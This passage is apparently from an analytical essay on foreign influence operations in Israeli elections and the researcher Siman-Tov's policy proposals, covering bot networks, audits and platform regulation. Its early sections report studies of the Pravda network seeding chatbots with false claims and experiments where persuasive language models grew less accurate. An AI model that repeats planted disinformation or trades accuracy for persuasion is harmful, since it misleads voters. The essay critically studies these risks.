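The best-known evidence comes from elsewhere and concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspected that their operators were publishing for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, in a way that assumed it was true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

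Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning about the source. They argued that chatbots draw on such sites when reliable outlets have written little or nothing on a question. This would explain the results without assuming that Russia has successfully manipulated the models.

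The two tests are less contradictory than their headline figures. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions were likely to produce a bad answer. Both results are consistent with a chatbot that does well on subjects with plenty of good reporting and badly on obscure ones. An operator can deliberately exploit a lack of good reporting, so the threat that Siman-Tov and Fridman describe remains under the rival explanation. But it is limited to questions that trustworthy sources have not yet answered, such as a new rumour about a polling station in a small town, rather than extending to polluted information in general. Both tests used models from 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

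### How far AI moves voters

Better fake accounts and polluted answers do not necessarily change votes. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that commentators had overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. In their view, a larger supply of false content does not make people pay more attention to it. They say voters already have more political material than they can take in, most voters are hard to persuade, and politicians and established media still have far more influence than anonymous accounts. This is consistent with what Orpaz and Siman-Tov saw in Israel, where most operations drew little response.

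The argument applies less well to conversation. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Talking with a model changed opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than reading a fixed message written by AI. The models persuaded best when their replies included many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

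These effects are real, but they arose under favourable conditions. The participants had agreed to take part and stayed in the conversation, whereas someone scrolling through X can ignore a stranger. A shift on a scale also doesn't necessarily mean a changed vote. The experiments are most relevant to the private messages that Iranian operators exchanged with Israeli activists. In 2021 each such contact took up a person's time and required good enough Hebrew, whereas a chatbot could keep up hundreds of them at once.

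These experiments are weaker evidence for Siman-Tov's concern about polluted answers, because the researchers instructed their models to persuade. A foreign state that plants a web page does not control a chatbot's instructions and can at most supply it with a false claim. That claim may still mislead people who trust the chatbot more than they would an unknown account, but the experiments did not test how large that effect is.

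### The 2026 campaign

The Knesset election scheduled for 27 October 2026 was the first in Israel since generative AI became widely available. In 2025, FakeReporter warned members of the Knesset that hostile states were running AI-powered networks far more advanced than the "primitive bots" of earlier campaigns, according to Ynet's *Foreign-run social media 'sleeper cells' trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. Ynet described one example, a fan group for the Labor politician Naama Lazimi, as Iranian-run and reported that it had stayed online despite repeated alerts to Meta.

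In the summer an account named "Daniel Omer" posted a picture with a caption that appeared to wish on Netanyahu the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator executed with his wife in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters circulated it widely as proof of incitement against him. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that FakeReporter thought the account belonged to an Iranian operation. The post spread because it was useful to the people it attacked, and the quality of the text or picture mattered little. Siman-Tov similarly wrote in The Jerusalem Post that some domestic actors amplify foreign operations that suit their interests.

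Other organisations also found foreign activity. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes a report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on networks from Iran, Russia and Qatar. According to *Political interference* (Israel National News, 2026), an investigation by the broadcaster Kan found in early October that foreign-linked bot networks active on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, had returned and were trying to influence political debate.

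Siman-Tov gives his own account of the campaign in an INSS report written with Citrinowicz, Amit Cohen, Reut David, Gitit Bar-On and Amit Sharon. Dana Guterzon summarised the report on 22 October in *Iran, Russia and the Muslim Brotherhood* (2026), on the Israeli news site Mako. The report appears to be the joint publication with FakeReporter that INSS lists under 1 November as *Ahead of the 2026 Elections*. Siman-Tov and his co-authors followed Isnad on X with collection tools from the company Xpoz. For the rest, they used FakeReporter's documentation and research by the companies Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky. For Isnad at least, this improves on the screenshots in the 2024 study, because researchers who collect posts as they appear can look for patterns across accounts.

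The report covers Iran, Isnad and Doppelgänger, a Russian network that, according to the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), has run a Hebrew campaign since 2023. Siman-Tov and his colleagues found no evidence that the three coordinated their work on Israel. They classed most of the activity as existing campaigns intensified during an election period, rather than attempts to influence the election itself, and judged that changing votes was at most a secondary aim. The operators wrote about who was to blame for 7 October, the conscription of ultra-Orthodox men, religion and the state, and trust in the country's leaders. Their messages to different audiences sometimes contradicted one another but shared a tone of suspicion and despair.

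An invented woman, "Miriam Kozak", gained more than 20,000 followers on X, and her posts drew millions of views, according to Guterzon. By comparison, ADUK's Telegram channel had 770 followers in 2022. Whoever ran the Kozak profile also ran a Facebook group supporting Lazimi and posted inflammatory AI-generated content there. FakeReporter was sure that the profile was foreign but said only that it might be Iranian. X removed it in mid-October, after FakeReporter complained.

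Kozak is good evidence that a foreign persona can now reach a large Israeli audience and that its operators use AI, but not that AI is the reason she reached that audience. Establishing that would require comparing her account with similar ones whose operators wrote everything themselves. The view counts also do not show how many Israelis saw the posts or what they thought of them.

On 22 October the Shin Bet announced that it had identified and removed several accounts that were trying to influence the election. Rad (2026) reports in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* that the agency consulted the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. The agency said the campaign was foreign and aimed to sow division and weaken national resolve, but did not name a country. Researchers told Rad that the most dangerous time might come after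 the polls closed. The fraud claims of 2022 had also begun after the vote, when false reports about the count could most damage confidence in the result.

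## What he asks of the state, the platforms and civil society

Siman-Tov wants Israel to counter foreign interference year-round, with one body in charge, legal duties for the platforms and a recognised role for civil groups. He first proposed preparations for a single election and has since expanded them into a plan for a permanent defence. By the 2026 campaign Israel had put little of the plan into practice, and the Shin Bet announced its removals five days before the October election.

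### From a task force to a permanent body

Before the April 2019 election, Brun and Siman-Tov proposed a joint task force, a simulation exercise and a pact between the parties. The task force would have filled the gap they saw in the United States in 2016. The pact would have required a lot of restraint from the parties. Researchers for the State Comptroller of Israel found signs that paid campaigns had used bought or fictitious Facebook and Twitter accounts to promote parties in that election and the next two, but could not establish who was responsible.

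In 2019 Siman-Tov and Mor Buskila compared European responses to interference. Siman-Tov wrote about the role of civil organisations with Hervitz in 2021, and about regulating social media with Hayman and Hervitz in January 2023. Orpaz and Siman-Tov later cited the 2023 paper when they described a public council that a Communications Ministry committee had proposed. Leaders from government and civil society would choose the council, which would receive the public's complaints about foreign interference and help make policy.

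His most detailed list of measures is in the 2024 INSS study. Orpaz and Siman-Tov found that no Israeli body continuously studied interference on social networks, and recommended creating one. Its staff would track how operators change their methods, advise on when to tell the public about an influence network, and organise relations between the intelligence agencies and civil groups. Orpaz and Siman-Tov also wanted researchers to study Arabic, Russian and Amharic content as well as Hebrew, and to include TikTok and LinkedIn.

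They asked for a law to ban the trade in fake accounts, let the authorities act against the people who run them, and require platforms to find and remove them. A ban on the trade would hinder operators who buy accounts, but not those who open their own, as the people behind the 2022 boycott campaign apparently did. The platforms would also have to give Israelis a direct way to complain and to employ enough people who know Hebrew and Arabic. Orpaz and Siman-Tov went further and wanted the state to supervise and restrict the platforms' algorithms and business models. This would give the state much more power than having fake accounts removed, and they did not explain how a regulator would use it without affecting what Israelis can say.

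They also recommended removing any coordinated inauthentic behaviour suspected to be foreign, whatever its message or effect. This would keep a network from growing while officials wait for proof of harm. But suspicion is a low standard when investigators can rarely be certain that an operation is foreign. Mistaking the origin of accounts matters little if a platform removes all coordinated fake accounts anyway, but a government that demands a removal on the same suspicion may end up silencing its own citizens.

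### The American retreat and the European model

The United States had built much of what Siman-Tov wanted for Israel, but began to dismantle it in 2025. He described the changes in INSS's *The Trump Administration’s Withdrawal from the Fight Against Foreign Interference* (2025). In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The administration also put on leave the Homeland Security staff who had countered election disinformation. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's centre for countering foreign manipulation, which he claimed had spent more than $50 million a year censoring Americans.

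President Trump's supporters argue that federal officials have no authority to decide what is true. They say agencies called conservatives' posts disinformation to have them removed. Siman-Tov answered that foreign manipulation itself threatens free expression, and that the European Union detects it without infringing on free speech. He did not examine any European removals to support the second point.

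His evidence that the earlier American policy worked is also mixed. He quoted a description of the 2020 election as "the most secure in history", but American officials had said this about the voting systems, and he had himself criticised Israelis for confusing the safety of those systems with the safety of public debate. He also cited more relevant evidence, an intelligence report that the authorities had detected and thwarted attempts to influence the election.

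European law contains a partial answer to the American objection. According to the State Comptroller, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, reduce those risks, and publish figures on governments' requests to remove content. Citizens can therefore see how often their governments ask. Israel could copy the rule, but as a much smaller market it would have less power to enforce it.

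The transatlantic dispute also concerns open influence. The European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025) describes Vice President JD Vance's speech in Munich as a pivotal moment in the politicisation of free speech. American interventions in European elections followed, with open support for far-right and Eurosceptic parties in Germany, Poland and Romania. A European government could call this foreign interference under Fridman's definition. But the methods that Siman-Tov admires would be of little use, because investigators would have no fake accounts to find.

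In INSS's *Israel Is Not Alone* (2025), Citrinowicz and Siman-Tov also drew on Britain's experience to argue that Israel should define FIMI as a strategic threat, coordinate its ministries and pass a dedicated law. Britain had set up a Defending Democracy Taskforce in 2022 and passed a National Security Act in 2023. In July 2025 it began requiring people who act for foreign states to register. But that same month a parliamentary committee found that Britain still had no comprehensive strategy towards Iran and that its ministries coordinated poorly. A task force evidently does not guarantee coordination, and a register does not cover covert operators in Tehran who pose as Scots or Israelis, because they will not sign it.

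### Judging behaviour instead of content

Siman-Tov gave his fullest answer to the free speech problem in The Jerusalem Post in September 2026. He noted that foreign operators deliberately blur the line between FIMI and its domestic counterpart, DIMI, by joining disputes that already divide Israelis. The state may, and in his view must, act against a hostile foreign power, but it has to stay out of domestic political debate. Officials who move against a foreign network therefore risk being accused of helping one political camp. Siman-Tov considers fear of this accusation the main reason Israel has no systematic response.

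Siman-Tov takes his solution from the European Union. Officials should ask whether bots, invented people or coordinated accounts posing as citizens are spreading a message, not whether the message is true or proper, which a democratic state is badly placed to decide. "A bot has no freedom of expression," he wrote. Officials could then act against the disguised accounts and leave Israelis free to say the same things, however harshly.

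An example from the Comptroller shows why this is attractive. A call to join a lawful demonstration is legitimate when an Israeli makes it, but not when a foreign agent posing as an Israeli makes it to deepen social divisions. The words may be identical, so judging their content cannot distinguish the two cases.

Siman-Tov's plan has four components:

- **Resilience.** The public and the media learn to recognise fake content.
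- **Situational awareness.** Researchers openly monitor public debate in real time, along with the answers that AI engines give to election questions in Hebrew and Arabic.
- **Regulation and disruption.** Platforms have to manage risks and disclose where political advertising comes from, following the Digital Services Act and Israel's election propaganda law.
- **International cooperation.** Governments work together because the operators, the platforms and the debate itself all cross borders.

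Siman-Tov proposed that this work be led by the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, or by another body chosen by the government. That body would set policy and divide tasks between the security agencies and civil society. To prevent political misuse, he asked for oversight, transparency and reports to the Knesset. These safeguards are weaker than they seem, because the prime minister is usually a candidate and the government usually has a majority in the Knesset. The opposition would be more reassured if the body had an independent head.

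He wanted the government to set all this up immediately after the election. Until then, he wanted the Central Elections Committee to defend the vote against "external and internal threats alike". The Committee is independent of the government, so it is a sensible temporary choice. But defending against internal threats could conflict with his warning to keep the state out of domestic debate, and he did not specify which internal threats he meant.

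### Where the behaviour test falls short

Israeli political camps can use coordinated fake accounts too, as the Comptroller's research on the parties suggests, so finding such accounts does not establish that a foreign state runs them. Meta's rules ban coordinated networks of fake accounts whether the operators are foreign or local, so a platform can apply such rules without knowing who is behind a network. If an Israeli security agency may act only against foreigners, it still needs evidence of who the operators are, which is often the hardest thing to obtain.

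Siman-Tov could answer that platforms should remove all coordinated fake accounts, while the state should act only when it has evidence of a foreign operator. His 2024 proposals with Orpaz come close to this division of work, but his 2026 article does not make it explicit. Israeli parties that benefit from fake accounts would also lose them, which may make the idea less popular in the Knesset than a measure aimed only at Iran.

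His point about bots also covers only part of the problem. Real people run Isnad's accounts. They pretend to be Israelis, so his wider test of false identity still applies, but their posts are harder to dismiss as software. And once a real Israeli shares a foreign operator's post, removing the operator's account does not remove the share.

The test is even less suited to chatbots, because there is no fake citizen behind their answers. Researchers have to judge whether the answers themselves are accurate, which is straightforward for a polling station's opening hours but much harder for a disputed claim about a candidate. Siman-Tov did not explain how to monitor these answers without making the judgements about truth that he wants the state to avoid.

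### Removal and exposure

The Cyber Unit in Israel's State Attorney's Office already asks platforms to remove material. In a case brought by Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, the High Court called the unit's work essential to national security and social order. But the judges were troubled that no primary legislation clearly authorised it, and recommended that the Knesset pass some. Orpaz and Siman-Tov reported the ruling in the INSS study and asked for legislation against the operators of fake accounts. They also argued that democracy suffers less when civilians report suspicious accounts than when security agencies do. Civilian reporting may reduce surveillance, but if a state unit still sends the removal requests, it would still need clear authority in law.

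The unit's growing caseload makes the legal question more pressing. According to the State Comptroller, requests to the unit rose from about 8,600 in 2021 to more than 106,000 in 2024, partly because of the war. Platforms did not comply with roughly 15 to 25% of the requests it passed on. The unit could not tell the auditors how many requests concerned foreign influence, so nobody knows how well such requests work against it.

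The unit also applies a content test. It contacts a platform only if the material is an offence under Israeli law and breaks the platform's rules, and if other considerations, such as the material's reach and freedom of expression, favour a request. Publishing false information by computer can be an offence, but a foreign agent's call to attend a lawful demonstration may not be. The Knesset would probably have to make the foreign operator's disguise itself unlawful before the unit could apply Siman-Tov's test.

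Orpaz and Siman-Tov acknowledged that publicly exposing a network can encourage its operators by showing them that they have made an impression, and that politicians can use the exposed network to attack one another. They still concluded that exposure should be the rule, because it teaches people to be sceptical and to report suspicious accounts. They would consider a delay when national security is at stake or when researchers can learn more by watching, and proposed a forum of military and civilian advisers to help decide.

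By July 2026 Siman-Tov seemed more worried. He and Fridman wrote for INSS that foreign campaigns more often than not achieve their aim only after someone has exposed and labelled them. If that is right, it is doubtful that campaigns should be exposed as a rule. They gave no cases or figures for this claim, though ADUK's operators did post more on Telegram in the month after FakeReporter exposed them. Siman-Tov's September article offers a partial answer, which is that the public sees exposure by an independent civilian group differently from exposure by a government agency just before an election. Using a civilian group reduces the suspicion of political motives, but the operator still gets the publicity.

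### The 2026 audit and the "conceptual failure"

In the foreword to the State Comptroller of Israel's *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), Engelman wrote that by March 2026 Israel had no comprehensive national policy on the threat and no authority to lead the government's work. His findings match several of Siman-Tov's complaints:

| What Siman-Tov asks for | What the Comptroller found |
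|---|---|
| A lead body | None; the National Security Council favoured a new one in the Prime Minister's Office |
| Monitoring all year round | The Shin Bet has done some since 2020, but the national picture is incomplete |
| A role for civil groups | They contribute, but have no official channel for reports |
| Legal duties for platforms to manage risks | None |
| Public education | The National Cyber Directorate issued 51 warnings in 2025, but no body is in charge |

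The agreement is not fully independent, because the Comptroller cites several of Siman-Tov's publications. But the auditors also had the agencies' own documents. In its papers, for example, Shin Bet credits civil groups with helping to expose a set of Twitter profiles that a foreign actor ran around the 2022 election.

The Comptroller describes nine years of abandoned initiatives. In 2017 the Cyber Directorate found that no agency considered itself responsible. The National Security Council held meetings on the subject in 2018 and then dropped it. In 2023 the Intelligence Ministry planned a permanent monitoring centre that would include research institutes and civil groups, much like the body Orpaz and Siman-Tov proposed a year later. The government closed the ministry in March 2024 without making anyone else responsible.

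That August the head of the Cyber Directorate took the problem to Netanyahu, who asked for a proposal but warned that people might accuse the state of taking over public debate. The Directorate sent a plan to the prime minister's military secretary in September. In July 2025, after the auditors asked about it, Netanyahu's chief of staff replied that the plan had never reached the prime minister. The National Security Council had meanwhile left the subject to the Directorate. A month later the Directorate announced that it would deal only with influence that comes from cyberattacks.

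Siman-Tov and Fridman responded to the audit within a week in an INSS article. They supported Engelman's recommendation of a coordinating body in the Prime Minister's Office, but argued that the deeper problem was a "conceptual failure". They wrote that intelligence agencies treat interference as a matter of secret collection, so they struggle to warn the public quickly. Ministries that handle public messaging try to compete with better messages, which does little when an opponent is polluting the debate. Lawyers and civil groups concentrate on labelling and removing content. Without an agreed definition of the threat and a clear division of responsibility, they argued, a new body would repeat these failures.

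They took the Comptroller's title as an example because it refers to foreign "influence", much of which is legitimate. The criticism is fair to the title but not to the audit, since Engelman distinguishes legitimate influence from hostile interference in his opening pages, cites Fridman's work on the terms, and limits the audit to disguised efforts to harm Israel.

The history of the Directorate's plan also weakens Siman-Tov and Fridman's argument. Officials broadly agreed in 2018 that the threat was serious, and the 2024 plan included much of the integration the two want, combining intelligence, public education and policy towards the platforms. The plan stalled because nobody approved or funded it, and a better definition would not have changed that. Siman-Tov's other explanation, that officials fear being accused of meddling in politics, fits Netanyahu's warning better, although confusion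 between offices may explain just as much.

Siman-Tov and Fridman added three recommendations to Engelman's. They wanted protection against manipulation to become a permanent part of national security strategy, with ways to measure the threat and the public's resilience. They also asked for a strategy that can adapt to new threats, and for sustained funding, technology and formal recognition for civil groups and academics. INSS could benefit from the last proposal, but state money could also weaken the independence that, in Siman-Tov's view, makes civil groups more credible than government agencies.

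### The official response in the 2026 campaign

Officials began preparing late. In February and March 2026 the National Security Council told the auditors that the prime minister would soon chair a discussion of the subject, but gave no date. In July Siman-Tov and Fridman noted some changes in the Central Elections Committee's preparations and complained that it had left them until the last moment.

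In 2024 the Committee gave the State Comptroller a list of three dangers: false claims that undermine confidence in the vote, false reports that a polling station has closed, and deceptions about candidates, such as a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Israeli rules offered limited protection against the last of these. An amendment to the election propaganda law requires transparency in messages that candidates pay for or commission, and a ruling by the Committee's chair applied the duty to identify the sponsor to online messages too. These rules cover who is behind a message, but not whether AI made it. After the 2022 election the Committee's chair, Justice Yitzhak Amit, called for further regulation of deepfakes, bots and fake profiles.

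During the campaign, removals depended heavily on outsiders. X acted against the "Miriam Kozak" profile only after FakeReporter complained, and Meta was even slower with the Lazimi fan group. Orpaz and Siman-Tov hoped to prevent such delays with a legal duty to remove fake accounts and a direct channel to the platforms.

A law passed in 2025 requires the National Security Council to draft a national security strategy whenever a new government takes office. Engelman recommended that the Council include foreign influence in the strategy.
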